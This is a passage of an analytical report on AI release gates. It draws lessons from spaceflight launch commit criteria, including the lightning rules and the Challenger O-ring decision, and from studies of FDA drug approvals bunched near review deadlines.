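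### Launch commit criteria and the lightning rules

Spaceflight has decades of records on gates of this kind. Launch commit criteria are the conditions that must be met before a rocket launches. For the Space Shuttle, NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background* prohibited launching through rain and, with some exceptions, for 30 minutes after lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path. It stated that the weather limits "shall not be waived." The launch director could also hold the countdown for a hazard that violated no written rule, but could not waive a violation.

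The current lightning standard, from NASA (2023), requires the weather to satisfy every criterion and the launch operator to have "clear and convincing evidence" that it does. Missing data therefore count against launching. The standard also forbids operators from switching off an instrument to appear compliant.

Modern lightning rules date from 1969, when lightning struck Apollo 12 twice during its ascent. Before then, the only rule was to avoid thunderstorm clouds. Roeder and McNamara explain in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* that a rocket and its hot exhaust conduct electricity and can trigger lightning in an electric field up to 100 times weaker than natural lightning needs.

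The rules changed again after an accident on 26 March 1987. An Atlas-Centaur rocket carrying a naval communications satellite triggered a lightning strike about 48 seconds into flight, according to *The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident*. The current disturbed the guidance computer, which sent a wrong steering command. The rocket turned sideways and began to break up.

The launch team had apparently kept to its rules. UPI (1987) reported that the weather was technically acceptable under the Atlas-Centaur guidelines. In the Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket*, John Busse, who led the investigation, said that, in his preliminary view, the team had broken no restriction, including one against launching with lightning within five miles. But sensors had recorded electric fields as strong as minus 7,360 volts per metre, and NASA would not have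 launched a Shuttle at minus 1,000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rocket May Have Sustained 9 Lightning Strikes*, staff used those readings only for Shuttle launches. The launch went ahead because the Atlas-Centaur rules did not cover field strength, the condition that mattered, although sensors were already measuring it.

The Air Force and NASA then set up an expert panel, and a major revision of the rules followed in 1988. NASA reports that no rocket launched in the United States has triggered or encountered lightning since. That is good evidence for the rules, but not proof, because strikes were already rare. Roeder and McNamara list only two launches with definite strikes and one with a possible strike between 1969 and 1987.

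Pressure on the unpopular conditions later led researchers to study them, and the results made the rules stricter as well as looser. Researchers who planned flights through clouds in 2000 and 2001 focused on the two rules that launches broke most often and that customers asked about most, as the six-condition example would predict. Their measurements supported a looser rule for anvil clouds (the flat tops that spread out from thunderstorms). Roeder and McNamara expected this change to improve launch opportunities by 30% on average when these clouds were present. The same measurements showed that the radar definition of a cloud's edge was too lax, and officials tightened it in 2003, two years before they loosened the anvil rule.

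It also helped that officials changed the rule after the launch, not during the countdown. In 1996, a rise in electric fields just after sunrise that looked harmless nearly stopped a Shuttle launch, but the field faded and the Shuttle left on time. Later that summer, NASA paid for balloon measurements, which confirmed that the effect was too shallow to be dangerous, and officials added an exemption to the rule.

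### How often launches are scrubbed

A scrub is a launch attempt that staff call off for at least a day. Maier's *Weather Delays on Space Launch and Recovery Operations* (2015) counted 779 countdowns at Cape Canaveral and the neighbouring Kennedy Space Center between 1988 and 2013, of which 522 (67%) led to a launch. Weather causes nearly half of scrubs there, according to Winters, so it stops roughly one countdown in six. Technical faults and other problems stop slightly more. A launch weather officer quoted by New Space Economy gave a similar figure for weather, 16%, in 2022. Roeder and McNamara report that before a revision in 1998, the lightning rules alone scrubbed 4.7% of launches from Florida and delayed 35%.

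The Shuttle did worse, launching on 135 of 255 attempts, or 53%, according to Staton and colleagues. An Associated Press analysis carried by CBS News found that only 47 of the first 118 missions launched on the day originally planned. That share is lower probably because it includes delays from before the countdown began. Technical faults caused more than half of the delays and weather about a third.

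These rates are for attempts that staff had already decided were worth starting, so the chance on a randomly chosen day would be lower. The conditions at these gates were also partly outside anyone's control. An AI developer controls most of its own conditions, so it has more ways both to meet them honestly and to loosen them.

The Shuttle record also shows how much lapsing conditions can upset an estimate. Staton and colleagues used it to simulate the Space Launch System, a large NASA rocket with many Shuttle parts, over a 30-day window. They ran the simulation first with every source of delay included, and then with each one alone:

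| Source of delay in the simulation | Chance of launching within 30 days |
| --- | --- |
| Ground systems only | 98.8% |
| Crew capsule only | 99.4% |
| Rocket only | 96.7% |
| Weather and sea conditions only | 100% |
| All together | 90.7% |

Multiplying the separate figures gives a 95.0% chance of making the window, or a 5.0% chance of missing it. The simulated chance of missing it is 9.3%, nearly twice as high. The month almost always contains a day with good weather, but the rocket may be under repair on that day. Repairs and refuelling limits also interact. Shuttle weather scrubs had a 67% chance of lasting only one day, while hardware faults tended to take longer.

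A later design change cut the window from 30 days to between 5 and 7. By then, the ground systems could refuel the rocket 48 hours after a first attempt but needed 11 more days before a third. The shorter window therefore allowed only two fuelled attempts, however many days had good weather. In the six-condition example, having two attempts instead of three lowers the chance of release from 73% to 58%. AI developers face a similar limit if outside testers can complete only one or two full rounds of testing in a window.

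### What waiting costs the person who decides

Scrubbing a launch cost between $150,000 and a little over $1 million in Roeder and McNamara's survey, which is small compared with the cost of losing a rocket. The rocket's owner pays for both, whereas an AI developer pays for a delay but may bear only a small part of the harm from a bad release.

Someone tempted to relax a condition compares the expected cost of waiting with the expected harm of going ahead, counting only what they themselves would bear. Relaxing looks attractive to them if:

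cost per missed date × expected number of dates until the gate opens > added chance of disaster × total harm × the share they bear

Suppose each missed date costs a company $20 million. With the six lapsing conditions, the gate takes another 2.8 dates on average to open, so waiting costs about $57 million. Suppose also that releasing now adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, which is an expected harm of $100 million. If the company would bear a tenth of that harm, its own expected loss is only $10 million. Relaxing the condition therefore gains the company $47 million, while leaving everyone taken together, including the company, $43 million worse off.

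Competition raises the cost of waiting. If there is a 50% chance that a rival will launch first, and losing the lead would cost $200 million, the expected cost of waiting rises from $57 million to $157 million. That exceeds the full expected harm, so the company would still relax the condition even if the law made it pay for all the damage. But much of the $200 million would go to the rival, so it is not a loss to society.

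The calculation leaves out executives' concern for people outside the firm, which may be strong, and it may understate the company's own losses, since a disaster could end the business. But a company worth $50 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so it wouldn't bear the full loss. The added chance of disaster is also much harder to measure than the cost of a delay. People who want to release the model can argue that this chance is 1 in 10,000, and the unmet condition may be the test that would have shown whether they were right.

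### A model of competing releases

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, analyzes competition between developers mathematically. Two firms each choose when to release a model that improves with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by the value of its model, discounted for the time spent waiting. The firm that releases first gets the larger share. Poorer models do more harm to outsiders, and the firms ignore that harm.

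A firm without a rival releases its model once the model's percentage growth in value falls to the discount rate. With a rival, each firm fears that the other will go first, so the first release comes at the earliest time when leading pays as well as following. In Qi's numerical example, where the first firm to release takes 70% of the market, a lone firm would release at 2.40 (in arbitrary units of time), competing firms release at 0.38, and the best date for society is 2.64. Most of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64 comes from the race and little from the harm that firms ignore, although other numbers would give a different split. A tax equal to the outside harm delays release only to 0.78, for the same reason that full liability fails in the invented case above. A minimum quality standard can achieve the best date for society, and voluntary commitments help if outsiders can detect and punish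 breaches.

Qi calls the preprint "preliminary and incomplete", and it has not gone through peer review. Its model assumes that more development always makes a system safer and that a perfectly developed system does no harm. This assumption fits high-risk AI systems badly, because further training can also give a system dangerous abilities that it lacked before.

Two of the results also look doubtful even under the model's own assumptions. Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, and cites the cluster of major AI releases in November 2025 as confirmation. But with the numbers in the example, a firm earns about 0.15 if it releases at the same moment as its rival, and about 0.21 if it lets the rival go first and follows at 2.40. The prediction of simultaneous releases therefore fails, though the argument that the first release comes too early still holds.

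Qi argues that if a regulator imposes a compulsory waiting period to review finished models, firms will declare their models finished earlier by the length of the review, and the public will get worse models on the same date. Qi calls this the most striking result, but the algebra in the appendix doesn't support it. The waiting period reduces the payoffs from leading and from following by the same factor, so the factor cancels out. Firms would then declare a model finished on the date they would otherwise have released it, and the same model would come out later. Until Qi repairs the proof, the preprint gives no good reason to think that a fixed review period makes released models worse.

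Peer-reviewed work supports parts of the argument more firmly. Qi adapts the method from Fudenberg and Tirole's 1985 article on technology adoption, which shows why a firm might move early to forestall a rival but does not deal with AI. Qi also cites *Racing to the precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which competing AI developers choose how much to invest in safety rather than when to release. That is closer to the choice a company faces at a release gate when it has already fixed the date.

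## Setting a decision date: what drug-review deadlines did to approvals

Reviewers at the FDA, the US drug regulator, have worked to fixed decision dates since 1992, and they do not profit from the drugs they approve. Researchers have compared the timing of several hundred approvals with what later happened to the drugs. These comparisons are the main statistical evidence on how deadlines affect safety decisions.

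### A deadline to decide

Before 1992, the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, drug companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire more staff, and in return the agency agreed to decide faster. The time limit for a standard drug, counted from when the company submits its application, was 12 months at first and 10 months after a 1997 law (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). The limit is six months for a "priority" drug, which treats a disease that has no good treatment or improves significantly on existing treatments.

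The FDA aims to meet its review deadline for nine in ten applications. No law requires this, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but missing the target could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

The FDA has to decide by the date, but it does not have to approve the drug. It can send the company a letter listing the problems, and the company can then supply more data or fix the problems and apply again. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, a study of first-time applications that failed between 2000 and 2012, sorts the problems into four groups: efficacy, safety, manufacturing and labelling. Refusing also takes relatively little effort from the agency, because the company has to do the remaining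 work. A reviewer who runs short of time can therefore meet the deadline without approving a doubtful drug.

Before approving a drug, reviewers have to settle the dose, which patients should not take it, and the warnings on the label, even when a trial has succeeded on all its co-primary endpoints. They usually settle the label last, when the deadline is closest.

### How approvals moved towards the deadline

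Carpenter and colleagues first examined whether the deadlines changed the timing of approvals. They used 1,034 new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient new to the market) that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved, allowing for staff numbers and for differences between large companies. The table shows how that chance changed compared with the same month of a review before the deadlines existed.

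| Type of drug and clock | Two months before the deadline | Deadline month | Two months after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority, 6 months | 2.1 times | 17.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Standard, 12 months | 0.4 times | 11.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Standard, 10 months | no approvals | 7.8 times | 3.8 times |

The article instead treats these figures as comparing one month with another under the same rules, and so reports that a priority drug's chance of approval rose eightfold between the fourth month and the sixth. But its "before" and "after" estimates for priority drugs are reciprocals of each other in every month (0.057 and 17.479 in the sixth, for example), as they would be if they compared the same month in two periods. On this reading, the figures still show bunching, but they cannot show an eightfold rise within a single review.

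The best evidence that the deadline caused the bunching is the 1997 change, which cut the limit for standard drugs from 12 months to 10. The figure for the tenth month rose from 0.4 to 7.8, and the figure for the twelfth fell from 11.7 to 3.8. It is hard to see what else could have moved the peak. However, the new peak is less sharp than the old one, and the difference between the tenth month and the two that follow it is not statistically significant.

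Bunching before a deadline is a sign of pressure on timing, but it doesn't show that anyone lowered the standard, since people finish many kinds of work just before it is due. If approvals bunched and refusals didn't, that would suggest a lean towards approval. Carpenter and colleagues left out refused drugs, partly because the FDA does not consistently release data on them. Researchers had to look at what happened to the approved drugs later to find out whether the approvals were worse.

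### The 2008 study and the FDA's reply

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published the first such comparison with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before the deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that many approvals came "right up against the deadline" and that this could have unintended consequences for safety.

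They tracked three outcomes:

- **Safety withdrawal:** the drug leaves the market because of the harm it does.
- **Black-box warning:** after approval, the label gains a boxed warning, the most serious kind, about a significant new adverse reaction.
- **Discontinued dosage form:** the company stops selling one version of the drug, such as a particular tablet strength. Companies often do this because sales are weak, so it is at best an indirect sign of a safety problem.

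In the original study, 14% of the near-deadline drugs later had a withdrawal or a black-box warning, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA disputed the data. Its staff could not replicate the numbers and wrote to the journal, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In the FDA's own data, drugs approved just before the deadline did not have a significantly worse safety record. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the agency's drug centre, said the differences between the two sets of data were not small. He also objected that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which would leave few others for comparison.

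Carpenter rechecked the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he conceded mistakes the FDA had found but said the agency's records also contained errors. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives his corrected figures for approvals between 1993 and 2005: 15% of the 88 drugs approved near their deadlines were withdrawn or given a black-box warning, compared with 5% of the 226 others. When he extended the data through 2007, the shares were 20% and 9.7%.

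The association remained in the corrected and extended figures, but it was weaker. The near-deadline drugs had nearly five times the rate of serious problems in the original figures, three times in the corrected ones, and about twice in the extended ones. The counts are also small. In the corrected figures, about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other had problems. If four of those 13 had not had a problem, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual test, so a dispute over a few records could change the conclusion.

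Throckmorton's "vast majority" looks incompatible with Carpenter's figures, in which only 88 of 314 drugs fall near the deadline. Resubmissions may explain the difference. The 2012 article counts months from a drug's first submission. If the FDA refuses a drug in month 10 and approves it in month 18, the article doesn't count that approval as near the deadline, even if it came on the last day allowed for the second review. Both could be right if the 2008 study counted the same way and Throckmorton measured each review against its own deadline.

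*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, an earlier paper by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, compared drugs from before and after the 1992 Act and found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. This does not rule out a deadline effect, because the paper tested whether drugs as a whole became more dangerous. The overall rate could stay flat even if the riskier approvals were concentrated near the deadline, especially since the fees also paid for more reviewers.

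### The 2012 follow-up

For the 2012 article, Carpenter and new co-authors analysed 337 new drugs from after the Act. They adjusted for the disease each drug treats, its priority status, the year of submission, the company's previous approvals and the number of existing drugs for the same disease. They also added safety alerts (safety-related letters, press releases and advisories from the FDA or the company) for the 247 drugs with data from 1996 onwards. The ranges below are calculated from the article's standard errors.

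| Outcome | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety withdrawal | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Discontinued dosage form | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The figure for withdrawals is the most striking but the least precise, since a range from 1.5 to 32 fits either a modest effect or an enormous one. The result for dosage forms could be due to chance. Carpenter and colleagues also matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs from other times. The results varied with the matching method, but none showed near-deadline drugs doing significantly better.

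Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage happens in the last stage of a review, though they say they did not test this mechanism. In a 2003 survey by the Inspector General of the health department, FDA staff complained of having too little time at the end, and the inspectors described a rush to finalise labels. Drugs under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that discusses risks and labelling in public. The evidence that this was true of near-deadline drugs in particular is weaker, because the result was significant in only one of two models.

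Three FDA officials, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, also rejected the new results. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argue that the 2012 analysis omits obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result) and uses data with several clear errors. After correcting the data and adding variables, they found the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". They were defending their own agency, but they also had better access to its records than anyone outside it.

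The main 2012 regressions don't include whether a drug carried a boxed warning at approval, a variable suggested by their colleagues' later work. Drugs with such a warning are nearly four times as likely to get another one later, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. If those drugs also take longer to review, because staff have to agree on the first warning, they would be approved near the deadline and have more safety problems afterwards even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues had already adjusted for priority status, another possible confounder because the FDA accepts more risk in a drug for a serious disease.

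In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found that, apart from an initial boxed warning and priority review, the easily quantified information in a review generally did not predict later problems. They conclude that reviewers may have been unable to foresee these problems, in which case more time would not have helped. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it, because a careful reviewer may notice something in the trial reports that does not appear in any easily quantified variable, and noticing it takes time.

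A separate team, Downing and colleagues, found the association again in newer data on all 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010 (*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, 2017). Near-deadline approvals made up 23.6% of them (Healio, 2017). After adjustment for other characteristics, these drugs had a rate of safety events 1.9 times that of the others, with a 95% range of 1.2 to 3.1. Most of the events were boxed warnings and safety communications, and only three were withdrawals. Carpenter's extended 2008 figures also give a ratio of about two, which is a more believable size for the association than the sevenfold figure for withdrawals.

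### Deadlines that nobody imposed

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked for the same pattern around dates with no legal force. They collected 3,312 American approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly through the year. Approvals were also about half again as common in the last ten days of each month as in earlier ten-day periods.

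Official targets can't easily explain this, since they differ between countries and the FDA reports its yearly output in September. Approvals rose before local holidays. They increased in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not abroad, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in Europe or America. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators like to finish pending work before a break.

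They then counted reports of adverse effects, comparing drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Drugs approved in December had roughly 20% more reports in both the United States and Europe. Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more in the United States and 8% more in Europe. In years when regulators left an unusually large share of approvals until December, the December drugs had even more reports.

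These estimates are less solid than the size of the dataset suggests. In its most careful version, the American December result is significant only at the 10% level. The regressions also count a drug once for each disease it treats, which gives 9,389 American observations from at most 3,312 drugs. They allow for correlated errors within a disease but not within a drug, so if the same drug's reports enter several times, the real uncertainty is larger than the published figures. A popular drug also collects more reports because more people take it, although the American results held up when Cohen and colleagues adjusted for market size.

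Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed December reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in America and Europe. They multiply 77 drugs approved in December by 1,200 reports each, treat a fifth of the total as excess, and count the 7.6% of those reports that involve a death. But a report records only a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and the calculation assumes that the rush caused the excess. They also acknowledge that laxer review could benefit patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious, though that would be a reason to loosen the standard all year rather than only in December.

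They argue that hurried reviewers approve drugs instead of refusing them because people judge regulators by the number of drugs they approve. Companies and patients complain about a refusal at once, but nobody can see the harm it prevented. The same reasoning would apply to a formal deadline.

### Hard cases may simply take longer

All of these results could arise without anyone rushing. Suppose the FDA reviews 200 easy drugs, of which 5% will later cause serious problems, and 100 hard ones, of which 15% will. Reviewers give every drug the time it needs. They finish 80% of the easy drugs early and 20% near the deadline, and the reverse for the hard ones. Of the 180 early approvals, 11 (6.1%) later cause serious problems, compared with 14 (11.7%) of the 120 near-deadline approvals. The near-deadline drugs have 1.9 times the rate of problems, the same ratio that Downing and colleagues found,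 even though the deadline did no harm in this example.

One result in their study fits this explanation. Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest. We would expect this if reviewers finish easy applications quickly, but not if speed itself were dangerous. The result doesn't rule out harm from the deadline, because reviewers can still rush the end of a difficult application.

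Cohen and colleagues tested the hard-case explanation more directly. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others in their chemistry or biological targets, and they had not been under review for unusually long. The researchers also checked whether companies timed risky applications to come due in December, and found that drugs due that month had no more adverse effects than others. This is good evidence that companies did not do so. It also raises a problem for the rush explanation, because many drugs due in December should also be decided in December and so show some of the harm. The rush may mainly affect drugs that were due at other times, but the test can't establish that.

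Comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved just after it would be more informative than comparing them with drugs approved at all other times. If the drugs approved just before the deadline are riskier only because difficult drugs take longer to review, then under a ten-month deadline, drugs approved in months 11 and 12 should be at least as risky as those approved in months 9 and 10. A sudden fall in risk after the deadline would count against that explanation.

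Even if drugs approved just before the deadline caused more harm than those approved just after it, that would not prove that rushing was the cause, because reviewers influence which side of the deadline a drug falls on. When something worries them, they can refuse the drug or let the date pass, then approve it later with more data and a better label. Late approvals would then be safer because the FDA had addressed those doubts, even if every on-time approval had received a proper review. The bunching of approvals before the deadline is evidence that reviewers have this control. The agency also meets nine deadlines in ten, so few first decisions are late, and many of the drugs approved in months 11 and 12 may be resubmissions.

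Carpenter and colleagues also compare drugs approved near the deadline with drugs approved after a similar length of review before 1992, when reviews had no deadline. This comparison supports their main result. But reviews before 1992 took nearly three years on average, so a drug approved in ten months was probably an easy case and would have looked safer even if deadlines had no effect.

There is strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. There is also fairly good evidence, though FDA officials dispute it, that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. Whether the deadlines caused those extra problems is still an open question. Rushed reviews are a plausible cause, and complaints from FDA staff support that explanation, but an unknown part of the difference probably comes from the drugs themselves.

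### Giving reviewers of an AI model a fixed time

Suppose a regulator, or a developer's own safety team, had eight weeks to decide on each new AI model. The bunching of approvals before deadlines is the easiest finding to carry over, because anyone with a list of dates can look for it. The developer would log when each condition passed or failed, and compare releases with and without a fixed date. If passes piled up in the last few days and failures did not, the late passes would be worth rechecking. The log has to include failures, which the drug studies lack.

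The link between late approvals and later harm would be much harder to study in AI. Carpenter's corrected figures were fragile even with 314 drugs. A researcher would need about 430 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious problems from 5% to 10%. No AI developer has made nearly that many frontier releases, and pooling several developers would mix different tests and standards.

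Outcomes are also difficult to track. In the study by Downing and colleagues, the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, according to HealthDay, and the median follow-up was 11.7 years, but developers often replace an AI model within a year. The most serious harms are also too rare to count, so researchers would need a milder outcome equivalent to a boxed warning, such as a serious safeguard failure that outsiders find in the first three months. This measure would have the same weakness as adverse-effect reports, because more people try to break a popular model.

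Approvals bunched before the deadline even though the FDA's reviewers don't work for the company whose drug they are judging, they lose little by refusing approval, and the company can't sell the drug without it. An AI developer's safety staff usually have none of these protections, so a deadline probably affects them at least as much, although nobody has measured this. A government body that tests models before release could be just as independent, but the FDA was independent and still wanted to show that it was productive.

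A fixed-length review should therefore make "not yet" an acceptable answer. If reviewers can meet the deadline by sending a model back with a list of faults, they have less reason to approve it despite them. The length of the review matters less if time is reserved for the last steps, such as settling who gets access and which safeguards must be on. Cohen and colleagues also propose a "holding tank", in which drugs approved just before a holiday are checked again afterwards, before they go on sale. For an AI model, this might mean that a pass granted in the final three days takes effect only after a second reviewer has checked it the following week. This would add a few days, but late passes are the ones most worth checking.

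## Deciding inside a narrow window: the record of spaceflight

Spaceflight offers far fewer cases than the hundreds of decisions in the drug-review studies, but investigators have reconstructed some of them almost hour by hour, while those studies show little of how reviewers reached any one decision. The best-documented case is NASA's decision to launch the Space Shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into flight, killing all seven people on board. The main source is the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), which prints long extracts of testimony from the people involved.

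The Rogers Commission traced the accident to a joint between two segments of the right-hand solid rocket motor. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping, and in this joint they failed. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract.

### A full schedule and a movable date

NASA had promised that the Shuttle would make spaceflight routine and economical, so the Shuttle had to fly often. In 1985 NASA projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that the nine flights of 1985 had already strained the programme, and doubted that NASA could have managed the 15 it had scheduled for 1986. Many contract staff at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or longer. Challenger needed roughly 300 parts, and technicians took 45 of them from other Shuttles.

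In *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that the drive for 24 flights "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and admitted that Congress had helped to create the pressure.

According to the Rogers Commission, delays to the previous mission had already pushed Challenger's launch from 22 to 26 January, and a bad forecast then ruled out the 26th. On the 27th, a faulty hatch handle held up the countdown until crosswinds at the emergency runway exceeded the limit, and managers called off the attempt.

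No physical launch window closed for Challenger on 28 January. One of the satellites on board was meant to observe Halley's Comet, but it was already too late for the best viewing conditions. When Thiokol's engineers first raised their doubts, the company suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. The tighter limits came in May, when NASA planned to fly Challenger again and two spacecraft had to leave for Jupiter or wait a year. The Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch.

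The crowded schedule also delayed evidence. Managers held Challenger's main readiness review on 15 January, while the previous mission was still in orbit. That mission had launched in cool weather, and an O-ring in one of its booster joints was damaged, but inspectors didn't finish examining the boosters until 19 January.

### Four years of damaged seals

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure instead of closing, which could leave the backup ring without contact. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". NASA kept the design, but in December 1982 it stopped classifying the backup ring as dependable.

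After that change, the joint no longer met a NASA rule that such systems must survive one failure. Headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. The Rogers Commission, citing interviews with two NASA officials, reports that the waiver was meant to let that flight proceed. The official who signed it denied any connection between the waiver and the flight.

The table shows how managers responded as the damage grew worse.

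| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | 70°F (21°C) | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody reported it at the next top-level review |
| February 1984 | 57°F (14°C) | Two primary rings eroded | NASA accepted some erosion on later flights |
| January 1985 | 53°F (12°C) | Gas passed primary rings and heated a secondary one | "Acceptable risk"; the top-level briefing left out temperature |
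| April 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | A primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the secondary one eroded | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each flight |

After the February 1984 flight, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches, and showed in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal, a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in a different joint, near the nozzle, eroded by nearly twice the calculated maximum. Managers blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure, raised the test pressure, and kept flying.

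A launch constraint was a problem that managers had to resolve, or explain satisfactorily, before each flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed this one and then waived it six times in a row. Senior officials above Marshall did not know it existed. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although nobody had fixed the joint. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system then listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called this an error, but as a result the constraint did not come up in Challenger's review.

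Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe return became a reason to accept the risk of the next flight. Six safe flights are weak evidence that the risk is low, since even with a 1-in-10 chance of disaster on each flight, all six would return safely 53% of the time.

### The engineers' temperature limit

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that temperatures at the launch site would fall to around 20°F (−7°C) overnight. Cold rubber is stiffer, so the rings would be slower to follow the metal as the joint opened. In the company's 1985 tests, a ring stayed in contact with the moving surface at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

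At a teleconference the evening before Challenger's launch, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching if the O-rings were below 53°F. That was the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous flight, in January 1985, not a known failure point for the seals. The joints were at about 31°F at launch.

Managers at Marshall replied that gas had also passed the primary rings on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, had inspected the hardware from both flights and said the damage was much worse on the cold flight. He could not quantify his concern when the managers asked him to.

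The flight record supported him more strongly than anyone showed that night. The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damage and saw no pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches with joints at 63°F or below had damaged or overheated rings in the main motor joints, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

The leak test could explain part of this difference. At the higher pressure, the test blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and NASA adopted that pressure for these joints just as the cold launches began. But the pattern also holds among the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure. Rings were damaged on all four cold flights and on two of the 11 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the six flights with damage would include the four coldest only about one time in 91.

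### How the recommendation changed

The second and longer teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, with people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. After Lund's presentation, Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's booster manager, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the advice of his engineers. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection, which at that point effectively gave the company a veto.

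Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of the launch, after 24 flights without one. He acknowledged that he may have asked whether the company expected him to wait until April to launch. His objection had some basis, because the written launch criteria did not include a joint temperature.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay, Boisjoly using photographs and Thompson a sketch of the joint. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said that they had to make a management decision and told Lund to put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would seal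 if the primary failed. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. Boisjoly described the same reversal, which matters most when the evidence is uncertain. If engineers think there is a 1-in-10 chance of losing the crew, they cannot prove that the launch is unsafe, but they are even further from proving that it is safe. Feynman pointed out that only one of the six joints on Challenger failed, so even the accident would not have supported a claim that cold makes every joint fail.

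In release-gate terms, the managers left the conditions as written that night but shifted the burden of proof and relied on a generous reading of an existing limit. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, understood that the motors were qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that this limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald replied that such a large mass of fuel would barely cool even after hours in air at 100 below zero, so on that reading the limit could not protect the seals.

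Nobody told the officials who made the final decision. Reinartz chose not to refer the matter upwards. At about 11:30 p.m., he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the Shuttle programme. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified after the accident that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the limit.

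### Normalisation of deviance

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer." According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission found more broadly that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident.

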